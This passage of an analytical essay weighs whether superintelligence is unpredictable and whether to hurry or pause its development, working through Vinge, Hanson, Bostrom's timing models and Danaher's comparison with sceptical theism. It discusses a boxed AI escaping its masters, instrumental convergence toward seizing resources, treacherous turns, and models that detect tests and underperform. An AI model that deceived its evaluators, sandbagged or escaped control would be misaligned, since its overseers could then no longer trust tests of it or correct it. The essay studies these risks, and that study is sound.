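The event horizon view could mean that today's trends will stop being a guide to the future, or that nobody can say anything about the future at all. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in his 2007 essay for MIRI on the three uses of "Singularity". The modest claim is that human brains have produced all our progress so far, so better minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, which makes the future "absolutely unpredictable".

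The weak reading is plausible, because a trend can end when its cause changes. The number of working horses rose for most of the nineteenth century as economies grew, then collapsed once engines could do the work. Extrapolation can also fail without new inventions. For example, Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of technology, once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

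But someone in 1900 who distrusted the trend in horses could still have reasoned about engines. An engine doesn't eat when idle and can pull more than a horse, so a cheap, reliable one would probably replace horses. They didn't need the trend to make that forecast, only knowledge of what people want from transport. So the strong reading doesn't follow from the weak one without a separate argument that every other way of predicting will also fail.

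Vinge didn't keep to the strong reading, that nothing can be known about what follows a singularity. He spent much of the 1993 paper describing what might follow. He expected minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem they were working on. He thought an immortal mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He warned that humanity might become extinct, and that the closest remaining equivalents of humans might be specialised programs whose devotion to their task we would consider insane. He also judged that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which is itself a claim about what that era would be like.

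### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson organized the most thorough early examination of Vinge's idea. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and anyone could join a debate on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

Hanson complained mainly that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block. Some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to think past the Singularity. Hanson quoted the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who said that the word ends inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does for Christians. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke these admirers.

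Hanson also disputed Vinge's suggestion that we might be to posthumans as goldfish are to us. He replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans have a general ability to form and explain ideas. Groups of people also understand things that none of their members could understand alone, such as how to build a complicated machine. A superintelligence might need concepts we don't have yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think nobody could explain them to us.

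This answers the goldfish comparison but doesn't completely remove the worry behind it. A forecaster has to produce an explanation beforehand, and a person who can follow each step of one may still be unable to do that. Most of us could eventually understand a proof we would never have discovered.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, made better use of the comparison with animals, concluding that we might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world that works fairly well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which would catch them, and cockroaches live very successfully in our kitchens. Finney's conclusion is encouraging because the thing we most want to know, whether we would survive, is fairly simple. But a crude model is least reliable when a cleverer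 being wants it to fail. People kill cockroaches with poisoned bait, for example, which works because someone designed it to look like food.

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what a superintelligence couldn't do. Faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible, because it would allow messages to the past. No machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Mathematicians have proved that certain computing problems have no efficient solution on an ordinary or a quantum computer. Vinge had once suggested that a post-Singularity world could achieve any goal that a human could state and whose success could be measured objectively, but he accepted that Nielsen had found counterexamples. These limits are predictions about every future, including those with superintelligence, but they don't help us tell the good futures from the bad ones.

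Bostrom thought we could predict much more from a superintelligence's values. It would have the power to arrange the world as it liked, so its values would largely determine what the world became. He proposed the "track hypothesis", which holds that the future contains a fairly small number of tracks, one for each value that might plausibly dominate, and that once events are on a track they follow it to the end. If the dominant value were pleasure, the superintelligence would gradually turn the matter within reach into whatever form held the most pleasure. We might not know what that form was or be able to imagine the experiences, but we would still have predicted something important.

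Bostrom made other predictions that depended less on values. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. He also saw that, on the strong reading, nobody would have a reason to try to make the world after a singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect it.

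His proposal for predicting a superintelligence's values now looks too simple. He expected the machine to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, so a forecaster could study the people likely to build it. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build a machine that turned the universe into park benches. But since developers now train their models instead of writing goals into them, a forecaster has to know both what the developers want and how well training works.

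Vinge softened his claim in his replies. He noted that these commentators objected mostly to unknowability, while the critics he usually met doubted that machines could ever equal humans. He defended a "mild form" of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past progress and harder to know about. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but its unconscious parts would supply it with extraordinarily good intuitions.

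He also said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson told the list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. So Vinge, whom people cite for the strong reading, was willing to argue publicly only for something close to the weak one.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

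Yudkowsky illustrated the strong reading with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. This is roughly true, because anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as it did by making them.

Yet a spectator who barely knows the rules can be almost sure that Deep Blue will beat a beginner, while being very unsure of every move. Chess players have a formula for predicting results from ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula uses no information about openings, tactics or the position on the board.

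The prediction also depends on the stronger player trying to win, which people overlook because it is so obvious in chess. A grandmaster who wants to cheer up a small child by losing will lose more reliably than a mediocre player could.

Suppose that a player with a 400-point advantage can lose on purpose as reliably as it can win, and let *q* be the chance that it wants to win. Its expected score is 0.91 if it wants to win and 0.09 if it wants to lose, so overall it is 0.91 × *q* + 0.09 × (1 − *q*). If *q* is a half, this comes to 0.5, the same as for two equal players, so knowing the player's skill doesn't help us predict its score. Making the player stronger pushes the two possible results further apart but leaves the expected score at 0.5.

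The same is true of a superintelligence. If we knew it wanted to cure cancer without harming anyone, we could be confident that it would find a cure, even if we had no idea how. We could be just as confident that we would lose if we knew it wanted something incompatible with our survival. The more intelligent it is, the more confident we can be in either prediction, but we need to know its goal to tell which one applies.

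### What almost any goal requires

We may be able to predict a little about a machine's behavior even without knowing its goal. Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would achieve more if nobody switched it off or changed its goal, and if it had more energy and computers. The same is true of a machine whose goal is to prove theorems or eliminate malaria. Each therefore has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, even if it values neither for its own sake.

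The case for pessimism relies heavily on this idea. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and convergence suggests that many of those goals would threaten us. We depend on farmland, water and air that a machine could use for something else, and we might also try to switch it off.

Vinge used similar reasoning in 1993 to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, so that one hour for the masters would last the prisoner about 114 years. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that also happened to set it free. This is a confident prediction about a superhuman mind, and it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. Convergence is a reason to expect this, since a machine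 can pursue most goals better outside a locked room than in it.

The strength of a machine's reason to seize resources depends on its goal. Suppose a machine can either work with the resources it has or try to seize ten times as many, and that it achieves nothing if people stop the attempt. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would make ten times as many by succeeding, so it should try if the chance of being stopped is below 90%. A machine with a limited goal might already have a 99% chance of achieving it, and be certain to achieve it with the extra resources. That machine should try only if the chance of being stopped is below 1%.

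A limited goal makes seizing power less attractive but doesn't rule it out, because a machine much cleverer than its makers might well have less than a 1% chance of failing in the attempt. A machine could also have goals about its own conduct, such as never taking what belongs to someone else, and more power wouldn't make up for breaking that rule. Or it might want to finish one task by Friday and then stop, in which case it would have no use for resources that took until Saturday to collect.

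Two of the 1998 commentators described circumstances that would also matter. Max More, a leading Extropian, expected a superintelligence to need money and the cooperation of people and companies before it could change much. While it depended on them, it would have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Nielsen pointed out that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. A superintelligence might likewise prefer somewhere we don't live.

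Vinge liked this idea, and suggested that superintelligences might move to the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck here with us. The comparison with bacteria is not entirely reassuring either. People leave most bacteria alone because killing them all would be difficult and pointless, but we use disinfectant on the ones in our way.

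Convergence therefore implies that we should expect a superintelligence to take things we need if it has an open-ended goal, can take what it wants and has no concern for us. The strong reading rules out even this conditional prediction. But convergence gives us no reason to think that the conditions will hold. How likely a dangerous goal is depends on what developers aim for and how far training misses it. Pessimists sometimes argue that the conditions are likely to hold because most possible goals are dangerous, but developers don't pick goals at random from all the possible ones.

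### Why ignorance doesn't mean fifty-fifty

Someone who finds all of this too uncertain may argue that if we have no idea whether a superintelligence would be good or bad, there must be a 50% chance of each. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

The trouble is that there are many ways to list the possibilities, and the answer depends on the list.

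| How someone lists the outcomes | Chance of a good one |
|---|---|
| Good; bad | 1/2 |
| Good; indifferent to us; hostile | 1/3 |
| Good because it is fond of us; good because it thinks it ought to be; bad | 2/3 |

All three people know equally little about superintelligence, and they disagree only because they describe the same outcomes in more or less detail. Noticing that "bad" covers two different cases can't make a machine less likely to be good.

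Equal probabilities are sometimes correct. We give each face of a fair die a one-in-six chance because we know that the die is symmetrical and that people throw it in a way that favours no face. Someone who had never seen a die, and knew only that it would land on a six or something else, would be foolish to bet on a six at even odds. Nobody has discovered such a symmetry between good and bad superintelligences.

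The problem also affects attempts to define unpredictability. In the 1998 discussion, Nielsen suggested that we can predict the future to some extent if we don't assign equal probabilities to every possibility. For example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but people had good evidence that he very probably would. The example works because an election has a list of candidates. There is no such list of futures for the universe, so a believer in the strong reading can't express total ignorance by giving each one the same probability.

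A person with no relevant evidence would do better to give a wide range of probabilities, such as 5% to 95%, and admit that it is too wide to justify a gamble. Narrowing that range requires evidence about what superintelligences would be like, and the most natural source is the behaviour of the AI systems that come before them.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher asked whether we could learn anything from such behaviour. He began with an old argument against the existence of God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. But much suffering seems to serve no purpose, as when a deer burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. So it probably serves none, and there is probably no such God.

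Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "probably is pointless". They argue that God knows vastly more than we do, and that we have no reason to think the goods and evils we know about are representative of all there are. For all we can tell, the deer's suffering is necessary for something we can't conceive of.

Critics answer that this defence also leads to conclusions its defenders would reject. If God may have unknown reasons for anything, he may have unknown reasons for lying in scripture. And someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding can no longer be sure they ought to help, since the child's suffering may be part of God's plan.

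Danaher found the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An optimist can propose keeping a new AI in a "box", a closed environment that simulates the real world, and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied that a sufficiently intelligent hostile AI would see that it could best achieve its aims by behaving well until it was too strong to stop. He called the moment it changed its behaviour the "treacherous turn". An AI might also pretend to be less capable than it was. So we can't conclude that an AI is probably benevolent because it seems benevolent, again because its mind is so far beyond ours.

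A calculation shows how much hidden aims limit what tests can tell us. Suppose, for illustration, that a new machine has a 40% chance of being benevolent. Benevolent machines pass every test. Of the others, 30% hide their aims perfectly and also pass every test, while the rest have a 50% chance of failing each one. After one passed test, the chance that the machine is benevolent rises from 40% to about 51%. After ten it is about 69%, and it stays there however many more tests the machine passes, because almost all the bad machines left are ones that no test of this sort can catch. If every bad machine could hide its aims perfectly, the chance would stay at 40% regardless of the number of tests passed.

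The calculation also shows that good behaviour never lowers the chance that the machine is benevolent, so the possibility of a treacherous turn isn't evidence of hostility. A pessimist who expects treachery needs some other reason to think the machine is likely to have bad aims.

In a summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher wrote that his comparison could lead to either of two opposite conclusions. One is that Bostrom's reasoning is absurd. Bostrom had described a moment when an AI first realises that it needs to deceive people, after which it might quickly hide that realisation. Danaher suggested that, since nobody knows what that moment would look like, IBM's question-answering system Watson might already have passed it and be hiding its abilities. An argument that leaves us suspicious of Watson seems to undermine our ability to learn anything about AI from experience, so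 perhaps we should reject the argument and worry less.

The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right and we should worry much more than we do. In that case, we should seriously consider shutting down every AI project and hope that no existing system is already deceiving us.

Danaher later conceded he had pushed the example of Watson too far. The researcher Kaj Sotala had pointed out that people knew a lot about how existing systems worked and could be fairly confident that none had reached that stage. Danaher still thought we might create a treacherous AI without noticing, because we have no good idea what to look for.

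The absurd conclusion doesn't follow, because suspicion is reasonable only for systems that could recognise a test and might have a reason to behave differently in one. A bridge can't do this, so engineers can test it without that worry. In 2015 no AI came close to doing it either, but O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can now tell tests from real use with high reliability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening in several of the properties that make monitoring AI systems possible.

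Some models behave differently when they suspect a test, according to O'Brien. They may underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or present themselves as safer than they are. There is some evidence that suspecting a test changes the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity and scored transcripts of its behaviour from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse than it otherwise would have.

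Still, Danaher's comparison is weaker because investigators could produce such a figure. AI researchers can, to some extent, examine a system's thoughts and study a series of weaker systems to see when they began to hide things, whereas theologians can't do either with God. In the calculation above, a tool that exposed two thirds of the perfect hiders would raise the ceiling from 69% to about 87%. The reasonable response to a possible treacherous turn lies between Danaher's two conclusions. Good behaviour is evidence of good aims to the extent that the test would have exposed bad ones, and nobody yet knows how to build a test that would expose a superintelligence's bad aims.

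### The believer's dilemma

On the strong reading of the event horizon view, nobody can know whether a superintelligence would kill us, be kind to us, or cure any disease. People often use the view against pessimists, but on this reading it rules out optimistic predictions too.

In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, the young Yudkowsky judged the Singularity to be good even though he thought that evolution, game theory and the familiar laws of physics would all cease to be guides. He rejected the question of what life would be like afterwards with the Zen reply "Mu", but answered "Yes" to the question of whether the Singularity was a good thing. He admitted that he couldn't model the Singularity, but he was confident enough to say that its probable moral value far outweighed humanity's.

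Vinge felt drawn to Yudkowsky's conclusions and was wary of them for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies had included the claim that something was both good and inevitable, and that such a claim persuades people whether or not it is true.

A believer can defend combining "Mu" and "Yes" with the chess example. A spectator can foresee that Deep Blue will win without foreseeing its moves, and we might likewise foresee that a superintelligence will do what is right without knowing what that will be. This is a respectable argument, and even Danaher has some sympathy for its main premise. He believes that if objective moral truths exist, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them, and he mentions the theologian Richard Swinburne's similar argument that a being who knew everything might have to be perfectly good.

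But the argument works only if we know the superintelligence's goals, and a claim about its goals is a claim about what follows the singularity. Believers who make that claim have given up the strong reading, so they can no longer use it to dismiss a pessimist who argues that most goals give a machine reasons to take our resources. They have to show that their own prediction is better supported, and the arguments that intelligence leads to goodness don't show that.

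Vinge faced the same difficulty in a short 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies. He wrote that the world after the Singularity would be in one sense "beyond human knowing", and that many people feared it because they thought of how humans treat animals. He preferred to compare it to bacteria, which swap genes so freely that the losers' useful genes survive, and to failed companies, whose staff take what they know elsewhere. He thought that if superhuman minds merged and divided as easily, competition might be more like sharing, and "it need not be a cruel world". The comparison with bacteria may be a good one, but if we know too little about superintelligences to learn anything about their behavior from how humans treat farm animals, we also know too little to learn anything about it from bacteria.

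## Is it more dangerous to build superintelligence or to forgo it?

Someone can accept that a superintelligence might kill everybody and still want to build one, because doing without it is dangerous too. People die every day of diseases that it might cure, and humanity could destroy itself in another way while it waits. Yudkowsky argued for haste on these grounds in 2000. In 2026, Bostrom calculated how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the sake of people now alive, and his high answers alarmed some of his admirers.

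### The case for haste in 2000

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to "stay that way right up to Apotheosis". He argued that delay would condemn people like them to die of old age without changing the choice humanity faced. In his view, someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

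Nanotechnology was the superweapon he feared most. More than a quarter of a century later, AI has advanced enormously, but nobody has built the molecular machines he expected, so his claim that they would lead to a war remains untested. The case for haste also depended on when they would arrive, and he was wrong about that. If AI researchers had spent ten extra years on safety after 2000, no nanotechnology war would have broken out in that time.

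He also thought that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, whatever safeguards people adopted. If humanity survived another thousand years, someone would create an AI or start enhancing brains, and in a million years even evolution would produce one. He pointed to the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. If a species could continue forever with minds like ours, an earlier one would have spread through the universe by now, so something must happen to all such species. None of this is a reason to hurry, because even if superintelligence is bound to arrive within a thousand years, it may go better in fifty years than in five.

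Today people more often argue that if one country holds back, a rival will build the machine, so holding back achieves nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal version, in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally. The risk therefore cancels out of everybody's calculations, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) has a more hopeful result. In its model, each state has a threshold of catastrophic risk above which a pause is its best response, even if it cares only about itself.

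The danger of superintelligence gives a country a selfish reason not to race only if its restraint would reduce that danger. Suppose a rival is certain to launch a superintelligence with a 15% chance of killing everyone. If a second launch would add no danger, the country faces the same 15% whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its decision. If the second launch carried an independent 15% risk, racing would raise the total to about 28%, and the country would have a selfish reason to stop. It would have a better reason if the rival were willing to stop too.

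Yudkowsky's remaining argument was the one behind Nonsuppression, that a ban would only drive the work into secrecy. He also expected fear of one technology to spread to the rest, so that a campaign for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end in a law against AI as well. He thought people who love AI and hate nanotechnology would end up fighting people with the opposite tastes, until they had all sabotaged one another. He supported stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, as with nuclear weapons, but thought that refusing to develop them was suicide.

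The point about secrecy is strong when a few people can do the banned work in a rented room. It is weaker for today's leading AI models, whose developers need huge data centres that are hard to hide. But the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so a ban would become harder to enforce over time.

### The surgery analogy

Several writers, including Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that it is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any particular day, but the chances add up. Surgery might kill him at once or give him many more years in better health. Bostrom likens the disease to the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds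 superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Unlike extinction, though, ordinary deaths leave other people alive, and a patient who dies in surgery has also agreed to the operation. Bostrom can leave out the loss of later generations because he adopts the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by how it affects people who exist now. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds.

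His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%.

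If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch would be twice as good, the two limits rise to 98.6% and 67%.

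The 97% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a 3% chance of a life 35 times as long gives you about as many years, on average, as the life you already have. Whether anyone should choose by that average is a separate question.

### How long should people wait?

Besides building superintelligence now or forgoing it forever, people could wait while researchers make a launch safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage of its current level each year, but 2.5% of the population dies each year in the meantime.

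A year's delay has three effects. It lowers the risk of a fatal launch. It also costs the lives of the people who die while waiting, each of whom would have had a chance of 1 − *P* of a very long life, where *P* is the current risk. And the survivors enjoy another year of ordinary life first, which is worth very little beside 1,400. Setting the derivative of Bostrom's formula for life expectancy to zero shows that waiting pays as long as the risk falls each year by more than

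*m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

At a 20% risk, this is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, it removes about 2 points in the first year, so waiting is only just worth it. After eight months the risk is down to 18.6%, safety work no longer reduces it fast enough to justify waiting, and the best choice is to launch.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
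|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's table prints 14.3 years in the bottom left-hand cell. A reader who rebuilt the model for the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found that it should be about 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

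When safety research progresses quickly, the best wait is short because the work is soon done. The best wait is often short when progress is very slow, too, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to build superintelligence immediately.

The model overstates the harm of waiting, though. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. At that rate, about 205 million people would die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The average of 40 years is reasonable, but most of those deaths are decades away, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model counts.

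At the real death rate and a 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile if it removes about 0.5 percentage points of risk a year, not 1.9. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and everything else in the model stays the same, the best wait rises from eight months to about eleven years. (It would be slightly shorter in practice, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.) Counting deaths from nuclear war and engineered pandemics would restore the 2.5% death rate only if they killed another 1.7% of humanity in an average year. Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same 2.5%, so most of their waits are probably too short as well.

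### Discounting and caution

Bostrom next considers people who care less about years that are further away. If each year of delay reduces the value of a year of life by 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. The 97% figure assumed that distant years count as much as near ones. With the discount, the same reasoning lowers the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never to about 44%.

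He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which shortens the waits again. This effect is limited because people who want to reach a better future still have a reason to improve their chances of getting there. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is never best at a risk above about 34%, even if life afterward would be infinitely good.

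Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He models this by having each extra year of life add less value than the last, using a typical estimate from health economics. The table shows how the best wait changes as he adds each assumption to the previous ones, when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

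| Assumptions | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus a life twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even the cautious people in the bottom row launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about 18% in one case and 21% in the other, partly because they aren't very cautious. Someone with Bostrom's curve would refuse a coin toss between dying and doubling their remaining life, but would accept if winning multiplied it by 2.6, measured in discounted, quality-adjusted years. Anyone who would refuse that bet too, perhaps because they have children to bring up, is more risk-averse than the people in the model.

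### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may also go faster at some times than others. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the period before anyone can build a superintelligence and a possible pause between building it and putting it into full use. Before it exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the system itself in confinement, and even get its help. He supposes that this brings a "safety windfall", in which risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months and 25% a year for the next twelve. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year, and after five more years to 2%.

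Together the two fast stages remove nearly half the risk in 1.3 years, and in many of his scenarios the best pause ends when one of these stages ends. For example, if the machine is available today with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and progress drops to 5% after 1.3 years, the best pause is 1.3 years. People would then launch with the risk at about 26%.

According to the model, they should often speed up the first period too, if they can. Suppose the machine is ten years away, an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The best plan would be to build the machine immediately, if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it almost nine years ahead of schedule. The risk at launch would be about 10%, compared with 8% for people who let the ten years pass and then paused for as long as the model advises. Bostrom summarizes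 this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

That advice relies on two assumptions that may fail together. One is that the windfall will be just as large for people who rushed, although they would have had less time to develop tools for examining the machine. The other is that they will stop. By Bostrom's account, a leading developer's advantage is "a small number of months", which might be long enough for the first stage of the windfall but not the second. A developer who sprints and then can't pause gets neither the windfall nor the additional safety that a slower developer gains each year.

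The best length of pause also depends on the death rate. If war or new bioweapons doubled it, the best pause would usually be shorter. If medicine conquered ageing without superintelligence, there would be far less reason to hurry. Assuming superintelligence was available now and carried a 50% risk, this medical advance would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 for people who discount the future at 1.5% a year. Even knowing that such progress was coming would strengthen the case for waiting. If deaths from ageing were sure to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would involve about as many of them as ten years at today's rate.

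Another model adds safety tests. The machine's risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the machine each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. People launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly.

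These gains are small partly because Bostrom assumes weak tests. But he also leaves out the possibility of a machine that plans a treacherous turn and would pass every test, which makes testing look more useful. In his model, a machine with a 95% chance of killing everybody fails 95% of its tests and gets no better at passing them.

### How a pause could go wrong

In the models, somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom stresses that nobody has such control, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

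Some of them concern timing and reputation. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. If campaigners warn of disaster but fail to get a pause, and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning. Campaigning could also radicalise some supporters, or provoke AI companies into uniting against the campaigners and sidelining safety researchers.

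A pause could also push work underground, to less scrupulous companies, or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would shift the work from civilians to the military, making it less open and increasing the danger of coups. Talk of a pause might convince governments that AI is a strategic prize. An international agreement could collapse into cheating, or into conflict over accusations of cheating.

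Even a pause that everyone obeyed would have drawbacks. Badly written rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger. The pause could cause a recession that left people fighting over a fixed stock of wealth. The world would spend longer exposed to existing AI, without the better AI that might have protected it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, which might be riskier than steady progress. Enforcement might require controls that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. And a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer deciding "not today" each time he reaches the cold water.

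The list is useful as a set of design problems, but it isn't a case against every pause, because no single pause could have all these faults. For example, a pause that nobody obeys can't also become permanent. But fixing one fault can make another worse. To prevent a sudden leap when the pause ends, governments would have to restrict chips and research as well as the training of new models, which would take more intrusive controls. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and he mentions only briefly that a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by attracting money for safety research as a more widely acceptable alternative.

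He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the listed dangers. A tightly enforced global ban would avoid some of them, such as a shift to military work, but would raise the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. As a middle option, he thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

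### Are the benefits real?

Bostrom answered many of the objections that readers raised in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Several complained that he had simply assumed the benefits. One asked why everyone would get the 1,400 years. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be about one in 80,000.

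That example is extreme, and milder doubts change the result less. Suppose that a launch that doesn't kill us has only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40. Average life expectancy after a survivable launch is then 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk for a choice between now and never is still 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it is about 25%. Under the simple model, risks that would horrify most people are acceptable unless one is very sceptical about the benefits.

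The commenter cousin_it pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death. If powerful people got an AI to obey only them, everyone else might end up in inescapable servitude. If we add this outcome to the calculation and assume that such a life would last 1,400 years and be as bad as the good life is good, each percentage point of its probability would cancel a percentage point of the probability of success.

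Others objected that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. One reader noted that Bostrom works through eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will defeat ageing in the next few decades. Another observed that his arithmetic makes an excellent case for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If cryonics had a 5% chance of giving someone 1,400 years, it would be worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 they have left, and it wouldn't endanger anybody else.

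Bostrom agreed that progress in preserving people or slowing ageing would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thought there was a decent chance that people could already be preserved well enough, but that hardly anyone wants to be, and that progress against ageing had been slow. This is a fair reply about what will probably happen, but a weaker one about what people ought to do, since a society willing to risk extinction for long lives could presumably first spend more on these methods, which carry no such risk.

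### Do people want only more years?

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things existing people want: that their children have happy lives, that the world not end, and that they live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that although concern for children favours a longer wait, concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and said most people already use devices they don't understand. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off.

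The last reply isn't satisfactory. Some people alive today want humanity to continue, and a calculation made on behalf of existing people shouldn't ignore that preference just because it concerns the future. Bostrom's calculation ignores it because he measures people's interests only in years of good life, a further choice that the person-affecting view doesn't require.

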